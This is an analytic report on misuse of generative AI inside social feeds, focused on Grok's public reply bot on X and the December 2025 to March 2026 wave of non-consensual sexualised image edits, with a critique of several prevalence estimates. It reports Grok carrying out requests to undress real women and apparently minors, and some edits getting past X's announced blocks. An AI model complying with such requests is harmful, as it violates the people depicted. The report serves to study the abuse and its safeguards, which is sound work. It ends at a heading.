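# How placing generative AI inside public social feeds changes its misuse

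## Private generation and generation inside a social feed

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or software in response to requests in ordinary language. Most people use them in private, where only the person who asks sees the answer. Since 2025, some social platforms have also let people use them in public, so that the request, the answer or both appear as posts that other users can see. The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot on X (formerly Twitter) developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. People misuse generative AI in both settings, for example to mock real people or make fake sexual images of them.

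A user can make the same request of an AI privately or in a social feed. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives this example from its sample of posts on X: "Could you make this person bald and obese?" Suppose the person is the user's neighbour. According to X's help page, the user can start a chat with Grok from an icon in the navigation bar. The user adds a photo of the neighbour, types the sentence and gets a picture or a refusal. Nobody else sees the exchange, and the neighbour finds out only if the user separately decides to send or post the picture.

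The same user can instead find the post in which the neighbour shared the photo and reply with the same sentence, adding the tag "@grok" to summon the bot. If Grok carries out the request, the altered picture appears as a new post in the neighbour's thread. Grok replies quickly. In a sample of 30,390 requests to check facts, *Fact-check?* (2026) measured a median delay of 59 seconds. The request also stays in the thread under the user's account name, and the neighbour, the neighbour's followers and any passer-by can see both it and the picture.

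The two versions differ in their deployment surface, the place and form in which people use a model. The chat is private generation, where only the person who asked sees the request and the output, unless they share them. The tagged reply is in-feed generation, where the request, the output or both appear on a social platform as soon as they are made.

### Kinds of deployment surface

A private chat, such as ChatGPT or the Grok chat inside X, does not publish what it generates. Bobek and colleagues note that most of the assistants that social platforms have added, such as Meta AI on Instagram, also answer one user at a time in private.

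Some private chats have a share button, so users can publish what they generate in a few taps. Meta's AI assistant can animate a picture or edit a video, and the result stays among the user's own media until the user selects it and taps Post. It then appears in a public feed, on the user's profile and in search results, according to Meta's help page, and other people can remix it.

A public gallery is a place where people browse what other users have made. The nearest live example is Pocket, a Meta app in which people describe a small game and the AI writes the code, though it is an imperfect example because it shows the games in a social feed. When Pocket launched in July, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences* that users can explore what others have built, and that the games can use a phone's camera and stored photos. The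 app was live across the United States by late August, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*.

In a feed of AI-made posts, the platform shows people particular posts they did not look for. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced one such feed, of short AI-generated videos, inside the Meta AI app. Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app by February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026), and videos posted from Meta's assistant now go to both apps. OpenAI has since shut down Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the decision in March, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave April 26 as the last day for the app and website.

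The most public kind is the reply bot, an AI account that posts a public reply in a thread when a user tags it. Grok became one in March 2025, when heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described users tagging it and questioning it publicly. It still worked that way between February 19 and March 27, 2026, when Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected its public replies for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar account on X.

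One product can have several surfaces. Grok has at least two, and a video made with Meta's assistant moves from a private chat to a feed when its maker taps Post. A risk assessment therefore has to examine each way people reach a model, because a single judgment of Grok would average over very different situations.

### Three things that "public" can mean

The word "public" covers three separate properties of a surface: whether other people can see the request, whether they can see the output, and whether the output goes to its target, the real person it depicts, describes or addresses.

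A request can be public even when it produces no output. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that tagged it. The unanswered requests were still public, and if one of them asked for a degrading picture of somebody, that person could read it. An output can also be public without its request, since someone who watches an AI-made clip in a feed may never see the prompt. And an output can reach its target without being public, as when a student makes a fake nude of a classmate in a private chat and sends it only to her.

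| Surface | Example | Can others see the request? | Can others see the output? | Does the output go to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Grok's chat window in X | No | No | No |
| Private chat with a share button | Meta AI's video tools | Only if the user shares it | Only once the user posts it | Not by default |
| Public gallery | Pocket | Depends on the design | Yes, once published | Not by default |
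| Feed of AI-made posts | Vibes | Depends on the design | Yes | Not by default |
| Reply bot | Grok when tagged on X | Yes | Yes, if the bot answers | Yes, if the tag is under the target's own post |

The last cell of the table depends on whose post the user replies to. A user who tags Grok under a stranger's selfie publishes the request and the generated picture, and also delivers the picture to the stranger. If the user does this under a fan account's photo of an actress, both are still public, but the actress may never hear of it.

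Most tags appear in replies. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests were inside existing threads, among posts in many languages from March to May 2025. Mei and colleagues found a share of about 94% in an English-language sample they took that autumn. Most of those replies concern a claim or a topic and have no victim, so the figures measure how often somebody could be addressed but give little indication of how often somebody is abused.

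### Misuse and how to count it

Misuse means using a model to harm someone, or to break the law or the service's rules. The requester is the person who asks the model for something. In the example above, the user is the requester and the neighbour is the target, but one person can be both. Fontana and colleagues confirmed that Grok had carried out 1,526 requests for sexualised images, 57 of them from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture. The other 1,469 concerned someone else, and most were probably non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), meaning AI-made sexualised depictions of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent. A wave of such edits began on X in December 2025.

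Reach is the number of people who see a post. Platforms often measure it in impressions, the number of times they displayed the post. A public post may reach few people. The median Grok reply in the autumn 2025 sample had 20 views after two days.

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. If 200 people ask for a nude edit of a real photo and the model produces 30, the rate is 15%. This rate is easy to confuse with prevalence. Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image ended in a sexualised picture of a real person. That figure is a prevalence because their analysis covered only conversations that produced an image, which excludes most refusals. A model that carried out every abusive request could have the same 3% prevalence as one that refused 90% of them but received ten times as many.

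Marginal risk is the harm a deployment adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Websites that "undress" photos existed before Grok could edit images on X. If a man who would have used one of those sites makes the same picture in Grok's private chat instead and keeps it to himself, the marginal risk is close to zero. If he would not otherwise have made the picture, the harm is new. If he would have made it anyway but it now appears under the woman's own post, part of the harm is new, though it is difficult to work out how much.

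### What people ask Grok for in public

Most of Grok's traffic is legitimate. Mei and colleagues collected 500 conversations a day between August 15 and November 17, 2025, sampling each hour in proportion to Grok's activity, and ended up with 41,735 interactions. They read several hundred to draw up a list of uses, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the whole set. On a test batch, its labels matched the researchers' with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), which is decent but leaves a fair number of errors.

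An interaction could count as more than one use. In about 51%, users asked Grok for information, such as the name of a song or the brand of a T-shirt. In 21.7%, they asked it to check facts, such as a rumour that Donald Trump had died in office. Users wanted support for their side of an argument in 18.9%, argued with Grok in 13.5%, and asked for opinions or advice in 12.8%. Creative uses appeared in 12.4%.

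Information requests are also the largest category in other counts, though the shares vary. Bobek and colleagues gave each of 169,137 requests a single label, classifying 36.6% as information and 17.8% as verification. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand estimated that fact-checking made up only 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X between March and September 2025, the news site Indicator reported. That is still almost 1.4 million requests. The shares probably differ mostly because each team defined a fact-check differently.

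Some of this use is more valuable than a private chat because other readers of a doubtful post can find the answer right below it. Of the posts in the *Fact-check?* sample, 84.4% never received a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and X may attach to a post, and only 3.3% displayed one. When a note did appear, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok's answers were quick, but only 30.4% named a source or gave a link.

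Calling on a bot may also spare people some abuse. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 corrections of false claims, half written by people and half made by summoning Grok. Within 24 hours, 72% of the human corrections had drawn a personal attack and none of the Grok ones had. The study observed 100 posts without random assignment, so it can't establish that Grok caused the difference. People who call on a bot may differ in tone or choose different disputes. That could explain some of the gap, but I would be surprised if it explained all of it.

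The public setting seems to change what people want from a chatbot. They seem less inclined to ask for personal guidance in front of strangers, and more inclined to ask about a dispute when they expect to be proved right. Mei and colleagues also sorted the interactions by Grok's role. In 42.8%, Grok acted as an advocate for the user's side, an adversary, or an arbiter of truth, all roles concerned with disputed claims. It acted mainly as a personal adviser in only 0.6%, although other studies find that advice is among the most common uses of ChatGPT and Claude.

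Harassment looks rare in these data. Bobek and colleagues put it at 0.4% of requests, or roughly 680 in their sample. That estimate is uncertain because their harassment category includes jibes that may be aimed at the bot, such as "How can you be this dumb?", and because "Who is in this picture?" counts as a request for information even when a stalker asks it. Both this sample and the autumn one predate the image-editing feature that X added in December 2025.

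Images remained a small part of Grok's traffic afterwards. Fontana and colleagues gathered about 2 million conversations in February and March 2026, of which about 51,000 contained a picture made by Grok. They confirmed sexualised pictures in about one in 1,300 conversations. But at the previous autumn's volume of around 13,000 Grok replies an hour, that rate would mean about ten such pictures an hour.

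### Holding the model and the user fixed

Comparing these figures with misuse of ChatGPT would not isolate the effect of the social feed, because the models have different safeguards and different users. Three-quarters of the accounts that tagged Grok in the autumn sample had posted more than 1,000 times on X. The comparison is also harder because, as Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) point out in *@GROKSET*, the large research collections of chatbot conversations contain exchanges between one person and one model, with no bystanders and no likes or replies to count.

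A fairer comparison keeps the model, its safeguards and the person the same and changes only where that person types the request. The total harm from one kind of misuse is the number of harmful requests, times the compliance rate, times the average harm per output. Moving the request to a public feed could affect all three. It may raise the number of requests, because someone who sees the picture of the bald neighbour may ask for another, or lower it, because some people would be ashamed to ask under their own name. It may raise the compliance rate if the safety filter checks only the latest post and misses abuse that is clear from the rest of the thread. The average harm may also rise, since the neighbour is likely to suffer more from a picture in their own thread than from one on a stranger's phone.

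## The wave of sexualised image edits on X, December 2025 to March 2026

Events on X at the turn of 2026 come closest to such a comparison, though nobody planned them as an experiment. In about three weeks, X made it easy to edit photos with Grok, users sexualised a very large number of other people's pictures, and X restricted the feature twice. Much of this took place in public replies, where outsiders could count it.

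### From the editing feature to the restrictions

Journalists had reported as early as May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photos when users asked. The practice grew after X introduced a feature for altering photos posted on the platform. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to December 29. On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), dates the surge in interest to that day.

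The Star's reprint of a Bloomberg article, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had used Grok to cut him out and sexualise her, and that a second had then made the result more revealing. She and her friends reported the pictures to X but heard nothing back, and the pictures were still up when the article appeared.

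On January 2, Reuters journalists went through ten minutes of public posts to Grok and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, DW reported. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. His post did not mention the images or show how much of the traffic came from them.

The first restriction came on January 9, or January 8 according to the Times, a difference that may be due to time zones. Grok began telling users who asked for a picture in a public post that they needed a paid subscription. The standalone Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that on January 15 people without a subscription could also still edit pictures on X itself by opening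 a photo, pressing the edit button and typing a request.

X announced the second set of restrictions on January 14. It said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it now stopped users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Journalists at The Verge could still get such edits the next day. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

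X therefore placed its earliest and strictest limits on the most public way of making these images. In January, users could still make sexualised pictures of people, but they increasingly had to do so in private and then post them separately. The extra steps may have deterred many people, but they didn't protect a target if someone still made the picture and shared it elsewhere.

### The company's account

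Musk first put the responsibility on users, writing in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 14 he added that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The Independent contrasted that remark with an estimate of thousands of sexualised images of children, but the two do not strictly conflict, because the estimate includes children in swimwear. X itself went further than Musk's remark, declaring zero tolerance for "unwanted sexual content" in general. Neither X nor xAI answered the Times's questions.

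X gave its fullest statement in April, after a committee of the British parliament asked what prevents people from using Grok for violence against women and girls. In *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, Fernández (2026) replied for X that its rules cover all posts by Grok's account as well as those by users, and that X may remove content or suspend accounts. The letter lists ways users can protect themselves, such as hiding their posts from strangers, blocking accounts and limiting who may reply. It then describes the safeguards that "X understands" xAI has built into the model: training and standing instructions to refuse harmful requests, and filters on inputs and outputs.

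The answer is general and omits the January wave, the restrictions that followed, and the number of Grok images removed or requesters suspended. Several of the protections depend on the target acting first. A costume performer who had tried blocking Grok told Bloomberg that it did not work. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) later concluded that the image tool had launched without proper safeguards.

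### Three counts of the January peak

Conger and colleagues got their image counts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, a rise from about 35,000 a day to about 490,000.

The reporters ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models to find out how many were sexual. One model identified pictures that contained women, and the other classified pictures as sexual or not. The reporters also checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. They call this estimate conservative, and it excludes pictures of men.

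The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a broader estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that comes to 3,002,712 images, though the method can support only a much rougher figure.

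With a sample this large, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualised image affects it much more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition as covering photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. If somebody asked Grok to brighten the sky in their own beach photo, the result could count.

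CCDH also did not look at the original photos or the requests, so its total mixes edits of real photos with pictures that Grok generated from text, and it may include images of people who had agreed. Some people certainly had agreed, as Indicator observed in early January that adult content creators were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to profit from the attention. Most of the three million images may well have been NSII, but CCDH's data cannot establish what share.

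The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, which scales to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any errors in judging age. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined a separate set of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Google's Gemini model flagged people who looked 18 or younger, and a manual check found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing among them. That is less than a third of CCDH's rate, but it covers an earlier week and uses a narrower definition. At that rate, there would still have been nearly 7,000 such pictures over CCDH's eleven days.

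Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15. The Independent gives this figure as a share of all the images, which looks like a mistake. Some images also stayed online at their direct URLs after the posts containing them were gone.

For the third count, Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed pictures an hour, far more than the leading undressing sites produced. Indicator reported this as about 6,700 in 24 hours, which is too low by a factor of 24. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both give the figure as hourly, and a total of 6,700 a day would be only about one-thirtieth of the Times's estimate.

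| Count | Period | What it includes | Sexualised images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Women only | At least 200,000 |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Adults and children, swimwear included | About 273,000 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 161,000 |

The highest rate is 1.7 times the lowest, which is fairly close for three separate methods. CCDH is a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. This makes it useful to have estimates of the same order of magnitude from a newspaper and an independent researcher.

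But Oh's and the Times's estimates probably agree partly by luck. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applies to the same 24 hours, Grok posted only about 190,000 images in total that day, well under half of the Times's daily average. Either the day was unusually quiet or, more likely, Oh's method caught only some of the images. Oh's higher share of sexualised images would then have offset the smaller total, bringing the result close to the Times's.

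CCDH's average includes two days before the peak. Over the Times's nine days, a 65% share would give nearly 320,000 sexualised images a day. This is well above the Times's floor of 200,000, which is unsurprising because CCDH counted men, children and ordinary swimwear. Together, the three estimates suggest that Grok published between 150,000 and 320,000 sexualised images a day at the peak, some of them with the subject's agreement.

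Smaller figures from the time are consistent with this because each covered only part of the activity. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on December 31, but only in the stream of images it was observing. Reuters counted only one kind of request.

Musk's post probably enlarged a trend that the new feature had already set off. The Decoder reports that the flood started after his bikini picture, and the fourteenfold rise in the Times's data seems to support that. But CCDH's total, which also covers the two days before his post, is larger than the Times's by 120,000 to 220,000 images. If the extra images all came from those two days, they averaged 60,000 to 110,000 a day, at least twice the rate of the week before. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a small difference between two large totals that may come from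 different data. It is consistent with Bouchaud's finding that 53% of the images in the Christmas-week sample showed people in minimal clothing, although that sample also includes the first two days of the surge.

### What Grok was still producing in February and March

The January counts stop when the restrictions begin. Fontana and colleagues started collecting data on February 19, five weeks after the second set of restrictions. They had first asked X for data under the EU's rules on researcher access, but X declined.

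They built their own sample instead. At random times each day, they used ten accounts created for the purpose to open the page that lists Grok's replies. Each visit returned about twenty of the most recent conversations, and by March 27 they had collected 2 million. For each conversation they kept the earlier post, the user's request and Grok's answer together, because an edit request that looks harmless on its own can prove abusive when seen with the photo.

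They then used Qwen3.5, an openly available AI model that can read images, to look for NSII. It checked whether the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It could process 50,041 of the conversations with a picture by Grok, since the images in the other 1,436 were no longer retrievable. It flagged 2,643 as meeting both criteria. One researcher reviewed all of these by hand and confirmed 1,526, so about four in ten of the flags were false alarms. The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the conversations processed, or 2.94% without those in which users presented themselves as the person pictured.

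The share stayed in the low single digits on most days, but rose above 4% on several and slightly above 6% on one. No single burst explains the total. X had announced in January that it had blocked such edits for everyone, but some were still getting through every week.

Most of the successful requests changed an ordinary photo a little at a time. Fontana and colleagues used a language model to draft 11 overlapping categories of request and assign them to the conversations. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of conversations, a sexualised outfit in 54.1% and the removal of clothes in 42.2%. They asked for changes of pose or camera angle in 20.2% and enlarged body parts in 10.3%. Three-quarters of the conversations fell into at least two categories.

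Only 5.2% involved replacing clothes with swimwear, even though the January wave was best known for bikini edits. X's statement of January 14 named bikinis as its example, so the block may have worked best against those edits. The data can't confirm this because they leave out most refusals.

### Who asked, and who was in the pictures

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the 19,998 people in the sample who got an image from Grok. Of these users, 669 appear only once. The other 170 account for 857 cases (56.2%), including 309 (20.3%) from the nine most active.

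These figures probably understate how much the abuse depended on repeat requesters. If Grok's traffic was close to its level of the previous autumn, the sample included about one in six conversations. Someone who made two such pictures would then usually appear in the sample once or not at all, so many of the 669 may have made more than one. The nine most active users average 34 cases each in the sample, so at that rate they may have made nearly 200 each in five weeks.

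Fontana and colleagues conclude that restricting repeat requesters would reduce the problem without ending it. As a rough estimate from their numbers, X would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, if it had suspended every requester after the first confirmed picture and nobody had come back under another account. The remaining 839 were each requester's first case, which only a refusal by the model or a check before publication could have stopped.

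In 85.9% of the conversations, the user targeted one person. Of all the targets, 80.9% looked feminine and 19.1% masculine. The model's labels for appearance matched those of human annotators 99.5% of the time. The targets were many different people. The two most frequent names, both famous women, appear in 28 conversations each, less than 2% of the total.

The share of targets who were ordinary people is much less certain. The model classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, and the rest as adult content creators, politicians and others. But when two researchers checked a sample of these labels, only 52% were right. The researchers often disagreed about whether somebody was a private person or a creator with a small following, which is hard to tell from a photo and a profile.

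Fontana and colleagues call the 22.7% conservative because some people in the other categories may also be private individuals. But the figure could also be too high, since some of those labelled private may be creators whom the model did not recognise. The labels support the claim that many targets were not famous, but not a figure as exact as "nearly a quarter".

### How far to trust the 3%

To test the AI model, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed well, with a kappa of about 0.73. Measured against their majority label, the model caught 98.5% of the requests for NSII and 98.3% of the cases in which Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues infer that it missed few cases overall.

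That inference is weaker than it looks, because the test included only 100 conversations that the model had not flagged. The percentages correspond to about one missed case among them. In the full data, the model did not flag some 47,400 conversations. If it missed 1% of those, about 470 more cases went unnoticed, and the true share is 4%. But one miss is too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the number of overlooked cases could be as few as a dozen or more than two thousand.

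The true figure is probably also higher because the images in 1,436 conversations had disappeared. Users or moderators had most likely deleted many of them, and people have more reason to delete an abusive image than a harmless one. In the extreme case that all the missing images were NSII, the share would be 5.8%.

Other weaknesses could make the 3% estimate too high or too low. One person made the final decision on every flagged conversation, to spare colleagues the material, and the three people who labelled the test set sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or counted as intimate. Each visit also returned about the same number of conversations however busy Grok was, so the sample overrepresents quiet hours. On balance, 3% looks closer to the low end of the plausible range than to the middle.

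### Why 65% and 3% are not a before-and-after

CCDH's 65% for early January and the 3% for February and March measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the restrictions removed nearly all of the abuse. CCDH counted every photorealistic image of a person in revealing clothing, whoever the person was and whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly requested a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had made it. An invented model in a swimsuit would count only in CCDH's study. Nobody has applied the stricter test to CCDH's sample, so the January share by that standard could be far below 65%.

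The people making images had changed too. In the first week of January anyone on X could get a picture from Grok for free, and many were joining in a craze. By February the public account made images only for subscribers. If the paywall drove away casual pranksters and left the people who make memes and illustrations, the percentage would fall even if Grok complied with abusive requests as often as before. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the prevalence rose, fell or stayed the same.

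The number of pictures almost certainly fell sharply. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts tagging Grok in the last week of December asked for an image, while only 2.5% of conversations in the later sample contained one. If traffic was the same as in the autumn, the confirmed cases come to about ten an hour, compared with thousands an hour in early January. Differences in definition could explain a severalfold gap, but hardly one of several hundredfold.

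It is harder to tell how much of the fall X's measures caused. Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users cut the number of images significantly. The technical block followed within a week, while governments were threatening action and users were tiring of the joke. Around January 9, Indicator had predicted that the requests would probably die down on their own. To separate these causes, researchers would need to apply one definition to images from both periods, including those that X or its users have since deleted, and to the requests that Grok refused. Probably only X could still assemble that record.

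## Removing the steps between making an image and publishing it

One explanation for the size of the January wave is that Grok's reply bot removed nearly all the effort, cost and delay between thinking of this kind of abuse and publishing it. Somebody who can act on a cruel idea in ten seconds will presumably do so more often than somebody who first has to find a website, pay for it and post the result elsewhere. The size of the increase depends on which obstacles were removed and how many people each one had stopped.

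### From four steps to one

Fontana and colleagues divide the older route to NSII into four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photo of the target, generating the picture in private and distributing it somewhere else. A reply bot combines all four in a single post. The tool is part of the platform, the photo is usually in the post above, and Grok delivers the picture by publishing it.

Deepfake tools were once hard to find and use. Cui, Wu and Zhang explain in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, that the early deepfake communities relied on face-swapping programs that took technical skill. Now there are websites that need only a photo. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* describes an analysis of 31 such sites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a counter-extremism organisation. Together the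 sites drew 21 million visits a month, and they appeared in ordinary Google and Bing searches.

The main remaining barrier was that a person had to deliberately look for a site that digitally undresses people in photos, and often had to pay. This excluded anyone who would never have thought to look for one.

Keeping image-making separate from publishing also gives other companies a chance to intervene. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 undressing sites, 62 of which used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A provider that objects to Grok's pictures would have to act against X as a whole, which is a much bigger decision.

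It was already easy to get a photo of a target who had posted some. But with the reply bot, a user with no target in mind can see a photo while scrolling and only then think of editing it.

People who generated an image in private saw it before anyone else did. Some must have felt ashamed or lost interest, and closed the window without posting it. A person who tags Grok sees the image at the same time as everyone else, when Grok's account posts it.

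An older case gives a rough idea of how many generated pictures used to go unpublished. The security company Sensity discovered a network on the messaging app Telegram whose members had used photos of more than 680,000 women to make fake nudes. About 105,000 of the pictures appeared publicly on the app, International Business Times reported, so at most about 15% of the women had a picture posted there. Members may have shared others privately, so the figure doesn't show that they kept the rest to themselves. When Grok carries out a request in a public thread, every picture it makes is published.

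Before image generators were built into social feeds, publishing an image took a separate decision. The requester had to choose where to post it and then upload it, without knowing whether anyone would look at it. These extra steps left time for second thoughts.

### How much a pause changes

In 2021, Twitter tested whether prompting people to reconsider offensive replies changed what they posted. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised experiment with 219,052 users. When someone in the treatment group tried to send a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive, a window displayed the text again with buttons to send, edit or delete it. The control group did not see the window.

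Users sent 69% of these replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Many of the revisions were cosmetic, such as putting asterisks in a swear word. Of 100 revised replies that the researchers compared with their drafts, 37 were less offensive and three were more offensive.

The treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. That average understates the effect of seeing the window, because most offensive replies never triggered it. Users in the control group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, but only about 2.1 of those qualified, partly because Twitter limited the window to two appearances a day. Users dropped or softened about one in six of the replies that triggered it. They cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the window, and a smaller share each time after that.

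All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, but the large sample and random assignment make the result hard to dismiss. It is less clear how well it applies to images. The window delayed people by only a few seconds, whereas the older route to NSII took minutes at least, so it should have deterred more of them. But the window also implied disapproval, which a slow website does not. It was also designed for people who post in anger, whereas somebody who thinks a bikini edit is funny may still think so an hour later.

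If a pause had stopped one in six of Grok's pictures, X would still have had thousands an hour. So if removing steps explains the surge, most of the effect must come from people who would never have looked for an undressing site.

### Did the reply bot cause the wave?

To blame the wave of abuse on Grok's placement in X's public feed, one has to show that X had more known abuse than services where people make images privately, that the gap reflects more abuse and not just more visible abuse, and that Grok's other features don't explain it.

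The usual evidence for a gap between Grok and other sites is Genevieve Oh's comparison. Over 24 hours, she counted about 6,700 suggestive or undressed pictures an hour from Grok, while the "other top five websites" averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg article. That could mean 79 for each site or 79 for all five. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot both write "combined", while The Decoder's *Elon Musk's X may have become the leading platform for non-consensual deepfakes* treats the figure as an average for specialised sites. All three were summarising Bloomberg, so they don't resolve the ambiguity. Grok's output was about 85 times that of the five sites together if 79 is their combined total, and about 17 times if it is the figure for each site.

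Either gap is large, but it probably concerns only publicly visible pictures. Indicator (2025) found that ten leading undressing sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, or about 13,000 an hour. If one visit in ten produced a picture, those sites were making 1,300 an hour, more than three times even the higher reading of Oh's figure. Most of those pictures presumably stay private. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) similarly noted during the wave that X was openly showing images of a kind that many people may be making privately elsewhere.

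Conger and colleagues' comparison with MrDeepfakes has the same limit. That site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, far fewer items than Grok published in nine days, though a video takes more work than a still picture. X clearly published more of this material than anyone else, but it is unknown whether people on X also made more of it than the customers of undressing sites did.

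The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Grok had been answering tags in public since March 2025. That May, Newcombe reported for Gizmodo that users who replied to a woman's photo with "remove her clothes" got a picture of her in lingerie or a bikini in the same thread. But only dozens of users seemed to be doing it. Grok began to refuse such requests after the press coverage, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The reply bot had therefore existed for nine months before the wave, and for some of that time it had produced these images on request without setting off anything comparable.

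By January, Grok was also free, easy to use for editing photos and weakly safeguarded, and the platform's owner, Elon Musk, was promoting it. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* counted at least 30 posts in which Musk celebrated Grok's users and features on January 7 and 8 alone. It also cites a CNN report that Musk had complained about the limits on Grok's image tools at a meeting shortly before the wave of undressing images.

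Comparing Grok with a second reply bot helps separate the effect of putting an image tool in a public feed from the effect of its safeguards. Google released an image model called Nano Banana in late August 2025, and *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* (Marini, 2025) reports that people had used it for more than 5 billion creations by early October. Most of this use was in Google's own app. But in September Google also put the model on X, and Beebom's *The New Google AI Tool That Has Everyone “Going Bananas” is Now on X* describes how users could tag @NanoBanana in a reply to have a photo edited for free. At the time, the model led a public ranking for image editing. Like Grok, Google's bot edited images for free in public replies, and its quality was probably similar, but Google prohibits sexually explicit output.

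No comparable wave of abuse through @NanoBanana has come to light. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research nonprofit, observed in *Grok’d* that ChatGPT and Nano Banana were "far less visibly abused at scale", and concluded that even basic safeguards can work. The comparison is imperfect because CIR was judging the tools in general, not the @NanoBanana account on X, which is much less prominent than Grok's. Google's safeguards also sometimes fail. Wired found people using its chatbot to make non-consensual sexualised images.

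CIR also argues that better filters would have been easy to build. It collected 1,641 image requests from one hour on January 7, and more than half used similar or repeated wording that a filter could have matched. CIR found these requests by searching for keywords, though, which would make any collection look repetitive.

| Case | Where the picture appears | Safeguards against undressing | Reported scale |
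|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, May 2025 | Public reply | Weak, then tighter | Dozens of users |
| @NanoBanana on X, from September 2025 | Public reply | Stronger | No comparable wave known |
| Grok on X, early January 2026 | Public reply | Weak | Thousands of pictures an hour |
| Ten leading undressing sites, October 2025 | Private | None | Over 10 million visits a month |

These cases suggest that weak safeguards were necessary for the wave and that a public reply bot alone was not enough to cause one. Grok's weak safeguards would have led to many abusive pictures wherever people used it, but only the public reply bot automatically published every picture it made. The bot therefore probably made the wave larger, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

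### What X's restrictions can and cannot show

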